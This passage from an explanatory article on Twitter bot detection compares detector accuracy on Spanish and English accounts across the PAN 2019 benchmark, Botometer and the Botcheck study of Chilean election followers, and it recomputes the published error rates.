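Cresci and colleagues also criticise the follow-up studies. Gallwitz and Kreil used a different detection model from the original researchers on a different set of party followers, which could explain why they flagged a much higher share of accounts. They inspected only 0.04% of the flagged followers, and they counted people who posted through apps as human, although Cresci and colleagues define a bot as any account that is at least partly automated.

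A sample's reliability depends mainly on its size, so checking only 0.04% of the flagged followers is less of a problem than it seems. Finding no bots among 109 flagged accounts is compatible with a true share of up to about 3%, or some 7,000 of the 270,572 flagged followers. The sample therefore can't confidently support Gallwitz and Kreil's best guess of zero, but even at 3%, nearly all the flagged accounts would be human by their definition.

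Cresci and colleagues' complaint about missing accounts does not justify the vaccine study's count either. Even if all 11 deleted accounts had been bots, only 16 of the 132 selected accounts (12%) would have been automated.

The Botometer team has long advised against choosing an arbitrary cut-off. When Elon Musk's lawyers used the tool to estimate that 33% of visible Twitter accounts were "false or spam accounts", its maintainer, Kai-Cheng Yang, said the figure "doesn't mean anything", according to Techdirt's *Creator Of Botometer Goes On Media Tour*. Cresci and colleagues recommend trying several cut-offs, reporting how the results change, and checking some classifications by hand, even when the detector is well established.

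*Social Bots* suggests avoiding a cut-off where possible and comparing the whole distribution of scores in two groups. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser advise against comparing distributions to judge how common bots are, because they found that groups with the same share of bots could have very different distributions. A comparison of English and Spanish accounts could suggest a difference in bot share that doesn't exist if humans in one group tended to get higher scores.

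Rauchfleisch and Kaiser instead recommend sampling each language separately when checking a detector's classifications by hand. In the earlier example, where 47% of the flagged English accounts and 64% of the flagged Spanish ones were human, checking 200 flagged accounts in each language would very probably reveal the difference.

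## The 2019 English and Spanish benchmark

The main direct comparison of bot detection in English and Spanish comes from PAN's 2019 competition. PAN organises shared tasks, in which research teams test their software on the same texts to work out who or what wrote them. Of the 55 teams that entered, 41 submitted bot detectors for both languages, and 35 of those did better in English. The typical gap was only about three percentage points. Taken together, however, the detectors mistook 14% of the people who posted in Spanish for bots, compared with 8% of those who posted in English.

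### The corpus

*Overview of the 7th Author Profiling Task at PAN 2019* (Rangel and Rosso, 2019) describes a corpus of 11,560 "authors", each a file of 100 tweets from one Twitter account. In each language, half of the authors are bots and half are humans.

| | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Training authors | 4,120 | 3,000 |
| Test authors | 2,640 | 1,800 |
| Bots in the test set | 1,320 | 900 |
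| Humans in the test set | 1,320 | 900 |

The teams had only the text of the tweets to work with. *PAN19 Author Profiling* (2019), the dataset's public record, lists tweets and labels but no profiles, follower counts or posting times, so the detectors could not use account history, which had been the strongest evidence in Katyal's experiments. According to PAN's web page for the task, *Bots and Gender Profiling 2019* (2019), the organisers left the tweets as users had posted them. The files include retweets, and a Spanish author's file can contain some tweets in other languages. The detectors ran without an internet connection, so they could count links but not follow them.

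Some of the bots came from older collections, including caverlee-2011, cresci-2015 and cresci-2017. Twitter had since removed many bots, so Rangel and Rosso searched for new ones using phrases such as "I'm a bot". They discarded any account on which their annotators disagreed, which probably made the test easier. They required at least two annotators to agree, although *Overview of PAN 2019* (Daelemans, Kestemont and colleagues, 2019) gives the minimum as three. The human authors came from PAN's earlier competitions on profiling Twitter users, and the organisers rechecked their labels.

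Rangel and Rosso sorted the bots into four types:

- Template bots fill in a fixed pattern, such as an earthquake report or a job offer.
- Feed bots share or retweet news about one topic.
- Quote bots post jokes or lines from books, songs and famous people.
- Advanced bots generate their own text, for example with a Markov chain, which chooses each word according to which words followed the previous one in its source material.

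The last type was advanced for 2019, but Markov chains often produce nonsense. The results therefore provide little evidence about bots that use current language models. The organisers kept the four types secret from the teams and used them only to analyse errors.

The teams submitted their software, and the organisers ran it on accounts the teams had never seen. Bacciu, La Morgia and colleagues (2019), in *Bot and Gender Detection of Twitter Accounts Using Distortion and LSA*, explain that each team could have only one run scored on the final test set. This prevented the teams from repeatedly adjusting their detectors to improve their scores on it.

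The benchmark did not prevent related bots from appearing in both the training and test sets. Rangel and Rosso report how many detectors misjudged the advanced bot @metaphormagnet "in the worst case". This wording suggests that the account supplied several of the benchmark's author entries, possibly in both sets.

### N-grams and a support vector machine

Juan Pizarro won the competition with a detector that counted character and word n-grams and passed the counts to a support vector machine. A word n-gram is a run of n consecutive words, such as "breaking news". A character n-gram is a run of n consecutive characters, including punctuation, so the first three 5-grams in "https://t.co" are "https", "ttps:" and "tps:/". Counting "https" is a way to count links in any language. Counting "jajaj", from the usual Spanish spelling of laughter, is much more useful in Spanish than in English.

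A support vector machine treats each author as a point whose position depends on these counts. It looks for a boundary that separates the bots from the humans with as wide a margin as possible. If the boundary is straight, the verdict depends on a weighted sum:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + c

Here x₁ is the count of the first n-gram, w₁ is the weight that the machine has learned for it, and c is a constant. A positive score means bot. Suppose a very small Spanish detector uses just two n-grams, with a weight of 0.03 for "https", a weight of −0.1 for "jajaj", and a constant of −1.5. Three invented authors would get these scores:

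| Author of 100 tweets | "https" | "jajaj" | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News bot | 95 | 0 | 2.85 − 0 − 1.5 = 1.35 | Bot |
| Person chatting with friends | 20 | 15 | 0.6 − 1.5 − 1.5 = −2.4 | Human |
| Person sharing news | 80 | 3 | 2.4 − 0.3 − 1.5 = 0.6 | Bot |

A real detector uses hundreds or thousands of n-grams. Many teams also gave extra weight to n-grams that were frequent in one author's tweets but rare in other authors' tweets.

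The organisers supplied separate training data for each language, so teams could train their Spanish detectors on Spanish text. An accuracy gap between the languages in this competition therefore needs a different explanation from the one for Botometer, which relies on English-based features.

Simple methods did very well. The top four teams all combined n-grams with support vector machines, and the best-placed neural network came eleventh. The organisers also ran a baseline, a random forest that used the 500 most frequent character 5-grams in English and the 2,000 most frequent in Spanish. It matched Pizarro's English accuracy of 93.60% but was 3.6 points behind in Spanish.

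Later work with neural networks did not improve on these results. In *Twitter bot detection using deep learning*, Kenyeres and Kovács (2022) tried 17 models on the English authors. The best was 90.0% accurate, slightly below the median entry in 2019. They trained on only about 2,800 authors and used the remaining training authors for tuning, which may have reduced the models' accuracy.

A detector can classify most accounts correctly from the layout of their tweets, without seeing the words. In *Bots and Gender Profiling using Masking Techniques*, Jimenez-Villar, Sánchez-Junquera and colleagues (2019) replaced every letter with an asterisk, leaving little more than word lengths, punctuation and emoticons. They tested this on the development set, which consists of accounts from the training data that PAN had set aside for tuning. Accuracy was 83.0% in English and 77.9% in Spanish, compared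 with 93.5% and 91.4% when the words were visible. Hiding the words therefore lowered accuracy by 10.5 percentage points in English and 13.5 in Spanish.

### How large the accuracy gap was

The size of the gap depends on which detectors one compares. *Naive-Bayesian Classification for Bot Detection in Twitter* (Gamallo and Almatarneh, 2019) describes one of the entries that did better in Spanish. The table compares it with other entries and with the overall results.

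| Accuracy compared | English | Spanish | English lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best detector in each language | 95.95% | 93.33% | 2.6 |
| Median detector | 90.57% | 86.98% | 3.6 |
| Average of all detectors | 86.15% | 84.08% | 2.1 |
| Pizarro, the overall winner | 93.60% | 93.33% | 0.3 |
| Johansson and Isbister, best in English | 95.95% | 88.17% | 7.8 |
| Bacciu and colleagues | 94.32% | 90.78% | 3.5 |
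| Jimenez-Villar and colleagues | 91.14% | 92.11% | −1.0 |
| Gamallo and Almatarneh | 81.48% | 87.67% | −6.2 |

The Spanish median in Rangel and Rosso's table is 86.98%, which matches the individual results. Their text gives the median as 84.08%, but that is the average. The averages are lower than the medians because a few detectors did no better than guessing.

Thirteen teams entered only the English task, so the English and Spanish medians and averages cover different groups of detectors. Comparing each team's own results in the two languages avoids this problem. Among the 41 teams that entered both tasks, the median lead for English was 3.2 points and the largest was 14.3.

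Some of these differences could be due to chance in the choice of test authors. If p₁ and p₂ are the accuracies in the two languages and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of test authors, the standard error of the difference is:

√(p₁(1 − p₁) ÷ n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂) ÷ n₂)

For Johansson and Isbister, this gives √(0.9595 × 0.0405 ÷ 2,640 + 0.8817 × 0.1183 ÷ 1,800) = 0.0085, or 0.85 points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side of the measured gap, from 6.1 to 9.5 points, so chance is very unlikely to explain the gap. Pizarro's interval runs from a Spanish lead of 1.2 points to an English lead of 1.7. Pizarro's detector may have been equally accurate in both languages, or it may have had a gap too small for the test to detect.

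Both intervals are probably too narrow, because the formula assumes that the authors are independent, which is wrong if several came from the same account. Selecting the top performers also introduces bias. The best of 54 English detectors probably scored higher partly by chance on the English test authors, which makes its lead over its own Spanish result look larger. Pizarro's Spanish score, the best of 42, is subject to the same bias.

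Comparing results from different teams helps show which gaps between the languages are stable. Bacciu and colleagues scored higher in English than in Spanish by 3.5 points on the development set, 4.3 on a preliminary test set and 3.5 on the final one. Jimenez-Villar and colleagues scored 3.6 points higher in English on the development set but 1.0 point higher in Spanish on the final test. Because of this reversal, their result is weak evidence that masking words suits Spanish.

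Gamallo and Almatarneh's higher accuracy in Spanish is more convincing. They used Naive Bayes, a simple method that treats each feature as independent evidence. On the development data, they tried six combinations of features, and accuracy was higher in Spanish with all six. The combination they chose for the competition had an accuracy of 90% in Spanish and 83% in English. Spanish accounts were therefore not always harder to classify, although this detector's English accuracy was well below the median.

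### People flagged and bots missed

Rangel and Rosso combined the teams' classifications to see which kinds of error the teams made. The accuracy and precision figures below are calculated from the teams' error rates.

| All detectors pooled | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Humans flagged as bots | 7.86% | 14.45% |
| Bots missed | 17.15% | 14.08% |
| Accuracy | 87.5% | 85.7% |
| Precision if half of accounts are bots | 91% | 86% |
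| Precision if 5% of accounts are bots | 36% | 24% |

The detectors mistook people who posted in Spanish for bots nearly twice as often as people who posted in English, although the two accuracies differ by less than two points. They also missed fewer of the Spanish bots, which kept most of this difference from showing in the accuracies. In a group of 10,000 accounts that included 500 bots, detectors with these error rates would catch 414 bots and wrongly flag 747 people if the accounts were English, compared with 430 bots and 1,373 people if they were Spanish.

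Rangel and Rosso swap the two Spanish error rates in their conclusion. The swap hardly affects the comparison because the rates are very close, and the false positive rate would still be 14.08%.

A better detector would wrongly flag fewer people than these pooled figures suggest, since they include some very poor entries. Rangel and Rosso do not break down the errors by team, so the effect of choosing a good detector is unclear. Pizarro's accuracy implies 169 errors in English and 120 in Spanish. The false positive rates would be 12.8% and 13.3% if every error were a wrongly flagged person, and zero in both languages if every error were a missed bot. Pizarro's nearly equal accuracies therefore do not show that the detector wrongly flagged people at similar rates in both languages.

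PAN ranked the teams by accuracy, so they had no reason to treat flagging a person as a worse error than missing a bot. If the teams required a higher score before labelling a Spanish-language account a bot, the difference between the languages might shrink, but they would miss more bots. The published results do not include the AUC or the scores needed to work out how much this would help.

The competition also asked teams to say whether each human author was a man or a woman. The detectors mistook men for bots more often than they did women. In English, they flagged 8.85% of men and 3.55% of women. In Spanish, they flagged 18.93% of men and 11.61% of women. The 11.61% figure is doubtful because Rangel and Rosso give the same percentage for Spanish-speaking women whom the detectors labelled as men. If it is right, the detectors were more likely to flag a woman posting in Spanish than a man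 posting in English.

### Which bots escaped

The detectors had trouble with different types of bot in English and Spanish. Rangel and Rosso do not state how many bots of each type were in the test sets. The counts below are consistent with the fractions in their results and add up to the correct totals.

| Bot type | English test bots | Spanish test bots | Missed by median detector, English | Missed by median detector, Spanish |
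|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template | 440 | 260 | 3.6% | 5.4% |
| Feed | 430 | 450 | 21.2% | 8.1% |
| Quote | 290 | 140 | 9.0% | 19.6% |
| Advanced | 160 | 50 | 24.4% | 23.0% |

Template bots were easy to catch in both languages, presumably because they repeat the same pattern often. Feed bots were much harder to catch in English, and quote bots in Spanish. The Spanish figure for advanced bots is the least certain because it comes from only 50 authors, some of which may have shared an account.

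A quote bot posts text that a person wrote, so its wording gives a detector little evidence that it is a bot. In English, 48 of 53 detectors missed an account that posted quotations about the footballer Lionel Messi, and in Spanish, 39 of 42 missed one that posted quotations about love. Generated text was sometimes easier to recognise. At most 13 of 53 detectors missed a bot that Rangel had built to write marketing posts while posing as a person, although he and Rosso had expected it to fool most of them.

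Some of the apparent errors may be mistakes in the labels. All 42 Spanish detectors classified one "feed bot" as human. Its bio was "Bot AMLOVER", a pun on the initials of Andrés Manuel López Obrador, then president of Mexico. Rangel and Rosso describe the account as automatically posting in his support. Another supposed bot, which 25 of the 42 detectors classified as human, belonged to a distributor of Japanese toys. Its bio described the account's author as a sociopathic robot and the evil twin of the superhero Ultraman.

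Both accounts may have been automated, but a search for accounts that call themselves bots will also find people who are joking. If the annotators took a joke literally, the detectors were right to classify the account as human, and similar mistakes in the training data would have trained the detectors to flag people who post like that. Rangel and Rosso do not estimate how common such mistakes were in either language.

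### People who share the news

The people whom detectors most often mistook for bots were mainly those who posted or retweeted news. The most frequently misjudged English-language user, whom 49 of 53 detectors flagged, had tweeted links about subjects such as a smart refrigerator. Botometer also gave this account 3.9 out of 5 for both its content and sentiment features.

In Spanish, 39 of 42 detectors flagged a friend of Rangel's who posted about public administration as a bot, and 35 flagged Rangel himself. Rangel uses Twitter mainly to share news that interests him, and one of his tweets the detectors analysed was about a paid version of YouTube. The two women most often misjudged in Spanish were flagged by 30 and 24 detectors.

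Bacciu and colleagues found other kinds of people among their English errors, some who had posted almost the same message several times and others who mostly tweeted Bible verses. Judged by text alone, such accounts look much like template bots and quote bots.

Bacciu and colleagues also tested their features one at a time on the development set:

| Feature used alone | English accuracy | Spanish accuracy |
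|---|---|---|
| Average number of links per tweet | 79.2% | 87.9% |
| Average length of retweets | 86.1% | 81.4% |
| Average number of emojis per tweet | 71.1% | 70.7% |
| Overall sentiment score | 51.4% | 68.4% |
| Punctuation patterns with the letters masked | 90.5% | 81.7% |

In Spanish, counting links was about as accurate as the median competition entry, which scored 87.0% on the final test set. Hays and colleagues found similar shortcuts in other bot datasets. On a real platform, this shortcut would risk mistaking journalists, academics and local councils for bots, because they also post a lot of links.

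The number of links could also help explain why the detectors flagged so many people in Spanish. Half of the Spanish test bots were feed bots, compared with a third of the English ones. If the training data had a similar mix, the Spanish detectors may have learned to treat links as stronger evidence of a bot. That would have helped them catch feed bots (the median detector missed only 8%) but also led them to flag more people who share news. It might also explain why they missed more quote bots, which have less reason to post links. Nobody has tested this explanation, and the public data do not identify each bot's type.

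Bacciu and colleagues measured sentiment with VADER, a tool made for English, yet its score was almost useless in English and moderately informative in Spanish. On Spanish tweets, the score may have depended mostly on emoticons and occasional English words. If bots and humans in this corpus used these differently, the score would help to separate them even without measuring sentiment.

### Differences other than language

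Most of these detectors were less accurate on the Spanish authors than on the English ones in the competition. The two halves of the corpus also differ in several ways other than language, so the results cannot show how much of the gap was due to Spanish itself.

The Spanish training set was 27% smaller. A detector usually improves with more examples, especially if it has to learn which of thousands of n-grams matter. Spanish words also take more forms, so the same amount of text is spread over more n-grams. To measure the effect of size, a team could have trained its English detector on only 3,000 authors, but Rangel and Rosso report no such comparison.

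Many teams also used different designs for the two languages. Bacciu and colleagues combined several support vector machines for English but used only one for Spanish, because a single one had done better in their experiments. Jimenez-Villar and colleagues left the 100 most common words unmasked in English and the 2,900 most common in Spanish. These choices were sensible for a competition, but they mean a team's English and Spanish results often come from different detectors.

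The mix of bot types also affects the comparison. The next table shows the overall miss rate for different mixes, calculated from the average rate at which detectors missed each type.

| Mix of bot types | English bots missed | Spanish bots missed | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each language's own mix | 20.9% | 16.9% | 4.0 |
| English mix for both | 20.9% | 18.8% | 2.1 |
| Spanish mix for both | 22.1% | 16.9% | 5.2 |

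These rates are higher than the pooled ones above, and Rangel and Rosso do not explain why. The detectors missed more bots in English with either mix of bot types, but the difference is more than twice as large with the Spanish mix, because half of the Spanish bots were feed bots, the type on which the English detectors did much worse.

The number of humans flagged depends on who the humans were and what the detectors had learned, not on the mix of test bots. Rangel and Rosso balanced the human accounts by gender but did not match them across languages by country, occupation or how often they posted links. The inclusion of Rangel and his friend also suggests that the humans were not a random sample of Twitter users. If more of the Spanish speakers than the English speakers used Twitter mainly to share news, detectors would probably have flagged more of them even if everyone had posted in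 English.

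## A Spanish detector compared with English-based tools

The PAN detectors could use only the text of tweets, and teams could train them on Spanish authors. Researchers who study bots in Spain and Latin America have often used Botometer instead, although its developers designed it for English posts. In *Detection and impact estimation of social bots in the Chilean Twitter network*, Mendoza, Providel and colleagues (2024) compared Botcheck, a detector they built for Spanish-language accounts, with Botometer and seven other methods. Botcheck classified 91.4% of the accounts correctly and Botometer 73.3%.

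Most of this 18-point gap probably has little to do with Spanish. Botcheck had trained on accounts from the same collection, while Botometer had not. In other researchers' tests, Botometer did even worse on that collection as a whole.

### Botcheck's features

The accounts came from TwiBot-20, which people had labelled. Its creators gave Mendoza and colleagues 6,511 labelled accounts that tweeted mostly in Spanish, of which 2,929 were bots and 3,582 were humans. Botcheck describes each account with 265 features from three sources:

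- the account's 100 most recent tweets
- its timeline, such as the share of its posts that are retweets or contain links
- its profile, including the username, bio, follower count and verified status

Most of the features come from the tweets. Botcheck takes 28 measurements of each tweet, such as its length, and summarises each measurement across the 100 tweets in six ways (mean, median, mode, minimum, maximum and variance). A bot that fills in the same template every time will have a variance in tweet length close to zero, whatever language it posts in.

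Sixteen of the 28 measurements, including counts of links, hashtags and emojis, work in any language. The other 12 need software for Spanish. Five are the shares of different types of word, such as verbs and nouns, and four count the names of people, places, organisations and other things. The last three are emotion scores from a list of about a thousand words that 720 psychology students in Spain rated. Some of those words may have different connotations in Chile.

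The bots in this collection posted more links and hashtags than the humans, wrote shorter tweets, and varied less in how many verbs they used. They also retweeted less, whereas studies of English-language accounts have found that bots retweet more. Mendoza and colleagues suggest that the Spanish accounts include few spambots that retweet heavily. The difference could also come from TwiBot-20 itself, since Feng and colleagues found, to their surprise, that bots across the whole dataset had posted fewer tweets than humans. A detector that had learned from other collections to treat heavy activity as a sign of a bot would make mistakes on TwiBot-20 accounts in any language.

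### The comparison

Mendoza and colleagues used five-fold cross-validation and kept the proportion of bots the same in each fold. They also ran two versions of Botometer. One flagged an account only if its CAP, Botometer's estimate of the probability that an account is automated, was at least 90%. The other chose whichever label had the higher score.

| Detector | Main evidence | Accuracy | Bots caught | Humans flagged |
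|---|---|---|---|---|
| Botcheck | Tweets, timeline and profile | 91.4% | 86% | 4% |
| Isolation Forest | Unusual accounts | 87.2% | 71% | 3% |
| RoBERTa, a language model | Tweets translated into English | 86.8% | 78% | 6% |
| Random forest | Profile | 86.8% | 71% | 11% |
| PAN 2019 winner | Character and word n-grams | 84.8% | 81% | 4% |
| BERT, a language model | Tweets translated into English | 84.7% | 80% | 11% |
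| Botometer, CAP of at least 90% | Language-independent features | 73.3% | 49% | 8% |
| Botometer, higher score wins | Language-independent features | 68.9% | 61% | 24% |

The two remaining methods, one of which looks for near-duplicate text, were about 85% accurate.

Some of the published figures contradict each other. The accuracy should follow from the last two columns and the numbers of bots and humans. For the random forest, that calculation gives:

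(0.71 × 2,929 + 0.89 × 3,582) ÷ 6,511 = 81%

The paper reports 86.8%. For the PAN winner, it reports 84.8%, but the same calculation gives 89%. The figures for Botcheck and Botometer are consistent to within a point, so an arithmetic mistake does not explain the large gap between those two. The ranking of the detectors below Botcheck is uncertain, though, and the PAN winner may have been only about two points behind Botcheck. That would be a strong result for a detector that uses no Spanish grammar tools and ignores profiles.

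### Language or unfamiliar accounts?

In each round of cross-validation, Botcheck trained on about 5,200 of the accounts and then classified the other 1,300. Botometer's developers had trained it on different collections. Its errors may therefore come from the language of the accounts or from dataset shift, meaning that the accounts differ from those it was trained on, and the comparison can't separate the two. Earlier tests showed that a detector can catch a much smaller share of bots in an unfamiliar collection, even when the language stays the same.

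Mendoza and colleagues used Botometer's "universal" scores, which leave out everything related to language, so its English word lists cannot have caused its errors here. Spanish could still have contributed to the errors if Spanish speakers behave differently on Twitter, or if leaving out the words removed useful evidence.

Language is unlikely to be Botometer's main problem, because Botometer did much better on the Spanish accounts than on the whole of TwiBot-20.

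| Detector | Accuracy on all of TwiBot-20 | Accuracy on the Spanish accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Botometer | 55.8% in the original tests, 53.1% in a 2022 retest | 68.9% or 73.3% |
| Random forest using profiles | 81.9% and 81.6% | 86.8% as printed, about 81% from its error rates |
| RoBERTa | 75.5% (2022 retest only) | 86.8% |

The figures for the full collection come from Feng and colleagues, who built the dataset, and from their 2022 retest of 35 detectors. The comparison is rough because the tests may have used different versions of Botometer and different cut-offs, and only Mendoza's study gave RoBERTa translated tweets. Still, none of the three detectors clearly did worse on the Spanish accounts.

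Botometer's CAP also greatly overstated how likely flagged accounts were to be bots. If 15% of accounts are bots, as its developers assumed, no more than one in ten accounts flagged at a CAP of 90% or higher should be human. Bots made up 45% of the Spanish accounts, so only about 2% of the flagged accounts should have been human, but 17% were. With the same recall and false positive rate, about half of the flagged accounts would be human if 15% of accounts were bots. Some of the apparent false positives may be harmless bots, which TwiBot-20's creators were not looking for.

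Comparing Botcheck with methods trained on the same Spanish accounts gives a better idea of what a Spanish detector adds. Botcheck led RoBERTa, one of these methods, by 4.6 points, about a quarter of its lead over Botometer. This smaller lead could have more than one cause, because Botcheck used timelines and profiles as well as tweets.

Mendoza and colleagues also tested several language models on the original Spanish text. BETO, a version of BERT trained on Spanish, was 85.2% accurate, compared with 84.7% for BERT on English translations. The difference is too small to show that either approach is better. FastText, an older method that represents words by their parts, was 89.7% accurate on the Spanish text. For these accounts, the choice of method seems to have mattered more than whether the text was in Spanish or machine-translated.

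To separate the two causes, researchers would need to run Botcheck and Botometer on accounts that neither tool was trained on. The Chilean accounts described below would have been suitable, but Mendoza and colleagues report only Botcheck's results on them.

### How many of the accounts were Spanish?

The number of Spanish accounts is surprisingly large. The 6,511 accounts would make up 55% of the 11,826 labelled accounts in TwiBot-20 and include 68% of its humans (3,582 of 5,237).

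Feng and colleagues do not break the dataset down by language, but their description does not suggest that most of its users speak Spanish. The accounts they started from included Nancy Pelosi, Amazon, the singer Sam Smith and the basketball player Stephen Curry. They report that the most common user locations were India and the United States.

Botometer's scores are also hard to reconcile with the count. If Botometer classified 69–73% of the Spanish accounts and 53–56% of the whole collection correctly, it must have classified only 28–40% of the accounts in other languages correctly. About 69% of those accounts were bots, so labelling them all human would give an accuracy of 31%. Botometer could have scored that low by missing nearly all the bots, but that would be strange for a detector designed for English. Different versions or cut-offs could explain part of the discrepancy.

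Anyone with the dataset could check the count by running language-identification software on the tweets. If many of the 6,511 accounts posted mainly in another language, the study would be weaker evidence about Spanish, although Botcheck would still have classified the accounts well.

### Botcheck without its Spanish tools

Mendoza and colleagues also retrained Botcheck without certain groups of features, a procedure called an ablation study. If accuracy falls sharply without a group, the remaining features cannot make up for its loss.

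| Version of Botcheck | Accuracy | Bots caught | Humans flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| All features | 91.4% | 86% | 4% |
| Without Spanish language tools | 88.3% | 81% | 5% |
| Without the features new to Botcheck | 88.2% | 81% | 6% |
| Without the language-agnostic features taken from Botometer | 86.7% | 78% | 6% |
| Without features of the tweets | 81.6% | 69% | 8% |
| Tweets only | 88.6% | 81% | 5% |
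| Timeline only | 80.1% | 70% | 12% |
| Profile only | 54.3% | 1% | 4% |

The Spanish tools raised accuracy by 3.1 percentage points, which means they classified about 200 more of the 6,511 accounts correctly. Most of the improvement came from catching more bots. The share of people posting in Spanish who were wrongly flagged as bots fell only slightly, from about 5% to 4%.

Even without these tools, Botcheck's accuracy was higher than that reported for any of its competitors. The tools may contribute somewhat more than 3.1 points. Botcheck also applies them to usernames and bios, but the paper counts the resulting features among the new features, so the version "without Spanish language tools" may have kept some of them.

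Running Botcheck on the same accounts with English tools would be a useful extra test. In the PAN competition, an English sentiment tool was more informative on Spanish tweets than on English ones. If English tools also added two or three points to Botcheck, the improvement would not depend on understanding Spanish.

Botcheck's most important features don't need Spanish tools either. To rank the features, Mendoza and colleagues shuffled the values of one feature at a time among the accounts and measured how much accuracy fell. The top five included how much an account's tweets varied in length, their average number of words, their average number of exclamation marks, and the variety of words in tweets that mentioned other users. A program can calculate all of these in any language, although normal values may differ between languages.

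The profile-only result is probably a mistake. Its accuracy in the table is 54.3%, slightly worse than the 55% from calling every account human. Yet the profile features include follower counts and verified status, and the competing random forest used similar data to catch 71% of the bots. Hays and colleagues found that verified status alone correctly classified 82% of TwiBot-20's accounts. Some profile data may have been missing when Mendoza and colleagues ran this version, so its result is weak evidence that profiles don't help classify Spanish accounts.

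### The Chilean election sample

Mendoza and colleagues then used Botcheck on accounts outside its training data. In November and December 2021, they collected the followers of Gabriel Boric and José Antonio Kast, the two candidates in the final round of Chile's presidential election. They found just over a million accounts, sampled 106,050 of them, and randomly drew 1,060 from that sample for people to label.

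Five annotators judged each account using TwiBot-20's guidelines, and the researchers kept the 875 accounts on which at least four agreed. The annotators labelled 71 of these as bots and 804 as humans. Botcheck caught 67 of the bots and wrongly flagged 20 of the humans.

| | Spanish accounts from TwiBot-20 | Chilean sample |
|---|---|---|
| Bot share | 45% | 8% |
| Bots caught | 86% | 94% |
| Humans flagged | 4% | 2.5% |
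| Precision | 95% | 77% |

The researchers conclude from the lower precision that Botcheck gets worse over time and needs regular retraining on new accounts. But precision also falls when bots are rarer, even if the detector works just as well. At its earlier error rates, Botcheck would have caught about 61 of the 71 Chilean bots and wrongly flagged about 32 of the 804 humans. Its precision would have been:

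61 ÷ (61 + 32) ≈ 66%

The actual precision of 77% was higher than this. In this sample, Botcheck caught a larger share of the bots than it had in TwiBot-20 and flagged a smaller share of the humans. The improvement may be partly luck, since a sample of this size is compatible with a recall from 86% to 98% and a false positive rate from 1.6% to 3.8%.

The result does not show that Botcheck will stay accurate over time. The Chilean accounts were only about a year newer than those in TwiBot-20, and followers of two politicians may be easier or harder to classify than the accounts in the original collection. Regular retraining is still sensible because new kinds of bot can appear at any time.

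The Chilean test was also easier than real use, because it left out 185 of the 1,060 accounts. The researchers could not access 52 of these, and the annotators disagreed about the other 133. TwiBot-20's creators had kept some disputed accounts after further checks, so the Chilean sample may have contained fewer difficult cases. If Botcheck had wrongly flagged one in ten of the 133 disputed accounts and caught no bots among them, it would have flagged 33 people instead of 20, and its precision would have been 67%.

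In the larger sample, Botcheck flagged 5,038 of the 106,050 accounts, or just under 5%. In the sample that people labelled, it flagged at least 87 of 1,060, or 8%, a difference too large to plausibly be due to chance. Mendoza and colleagues mention that a very large number of accounts in the larger sample were inaccessible. If the 106,050 includes those accounts, Botcheck flagged a higher share of the accounts it could examine than the 5% suggests.

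The researchers then estimated the flagged accounts' politics with a program that places accounts on a left–right scale based on the words in their tweets. It classified 62% of the flagged accounts as right-wing. It also placed 30% of the flagged accounts following Boric on the opposite side from him, compared with 4% of those following Kast on the opposite side from Kast. If precision was 77% throughout the sample, about 1,160 of the 5,038 "bots" were people, whose tweets also affected these percentages. The researchers could have checked whether the pattern held among accounts with the highest bot scores, which should include fewer people.

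Botcheck lists the features that most influenced each verdict. Mendoza and colleagues illustrate this with the account that posts weather reports for Chile's meteorological agency. They intend Botcheck to send Twitter evidence about likely bots, but Twitter would have no reason to act on a correct verdict about this account. Changes to Twitter's API have since greatly reduced the number of accounts Botcheck can examine.

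### Other detectors built for Spanish

Several earlier projects used Spanish-language accounts but relied on Botometer to label them. Mendoza and colleagues describe a detector that Castillo, Allende-Cid and colleagues built for Chile's 2017 presidential election and trained on accounts labelled by Botometer. A detector trained this way learns to reproduce Botometer's labels, including the wrong ones. Pastor-Galindo and colleagues also used Botometer to classify about 780,000 users who tweeted about Spain's 2019 general election.

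In their study of Chile's 2020 referendum, Graells-Garrido and Baeza-Yates looked for bots without using labelled examples. They used an Isolation Forest, which picks out accounts unlike most others. This suits countries where few bots have been labelled, but the researcher has to decide in advance what proportion of accounts to treat as unusual. An unusual account may also belong to a person, such as a journalist who posts far more links than anyone else. On the Spanish accounts from TwiBot-20, this method caught 71% of the bots, compared with 86% for Botcheck.

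In *Detection of Bot Accounts in a Twitter Corpus*, Díaz Torres and Rico-Sulayes (2021) wanted to show that linguists could build a bot detector for Mexican Spanish without programming skills. They collected tweets containing the hashtag #felizlunes ("happy Monday") and chose ten bots and ten humans, with ten tweets from each. Their 34 features included common Spanish words, hashtags, capital letters and tweet length. In cross-validation, the best detectors were 85% accurate with all 34 features and 90% accurate with only four.

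With 20 accounts, that improvement is one more correct verdict. A score of 18 out of 20 is compatible with a true accuracy between about 70% and 97%. The researchers also appear to have chosen the four features using all 20 accounts before running the cross-validation, which is a form of data leakage. One of the four was #felizlunes, the hashtag they used to find the accounts, so it may not help to identify bots in other conversations. The labels were also uncertain, because an account could count as a bot if only one of the three annotators thought it was one. The study provides better evidence that a detector is easy to build than that this one would work on other Mexican accounts.

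In Peru, Cornejo, in *BeBot*, presented a university thesis project that uses language processing to detect Twitter bots such as spammers and scammers.

Newer research from Spanish-speaking countries does not always focus on Spanish. GATV (2026), a research group at the Universidad Politécnica de Madrid, contributed to the Mastodon and Bluesky detector described in *Bots into the Fediverse* and presents it as a tool for decentralised networks. Ng and colleagues tested the multilingual BotBuster but did not separate Spanish from other non-English languages, so its accuracy on Spanish accounts is unknown.

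In a 2025 review, Rodič still described bot detection in Spanish as underdeveloped, but based that assessment on Mendoza and colleagues' paper. The review is therefore not independent evidence that the field has not advanced since Botcheck.

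## Finding out why accuracy differs between languages and reducing the gap

A detector may be less accurate on Spanish accounts than on English ones for reasons that have little to do with the language. Developers often have fewer Spanish accounts to train on, the two groups may contain different kinds of bot, and annotators may have labelled one group less reliably. These causes need different remedies. Better language software cannot correct wrong labels, for example, and a detector trained without examples of the local bots will still need them after the labels are corrected. A few experiments have changed one of these factors while keeping others the same, and they suggest that differences between the accounts can matter as much as the words in their posts.

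### The BotBuster comparison

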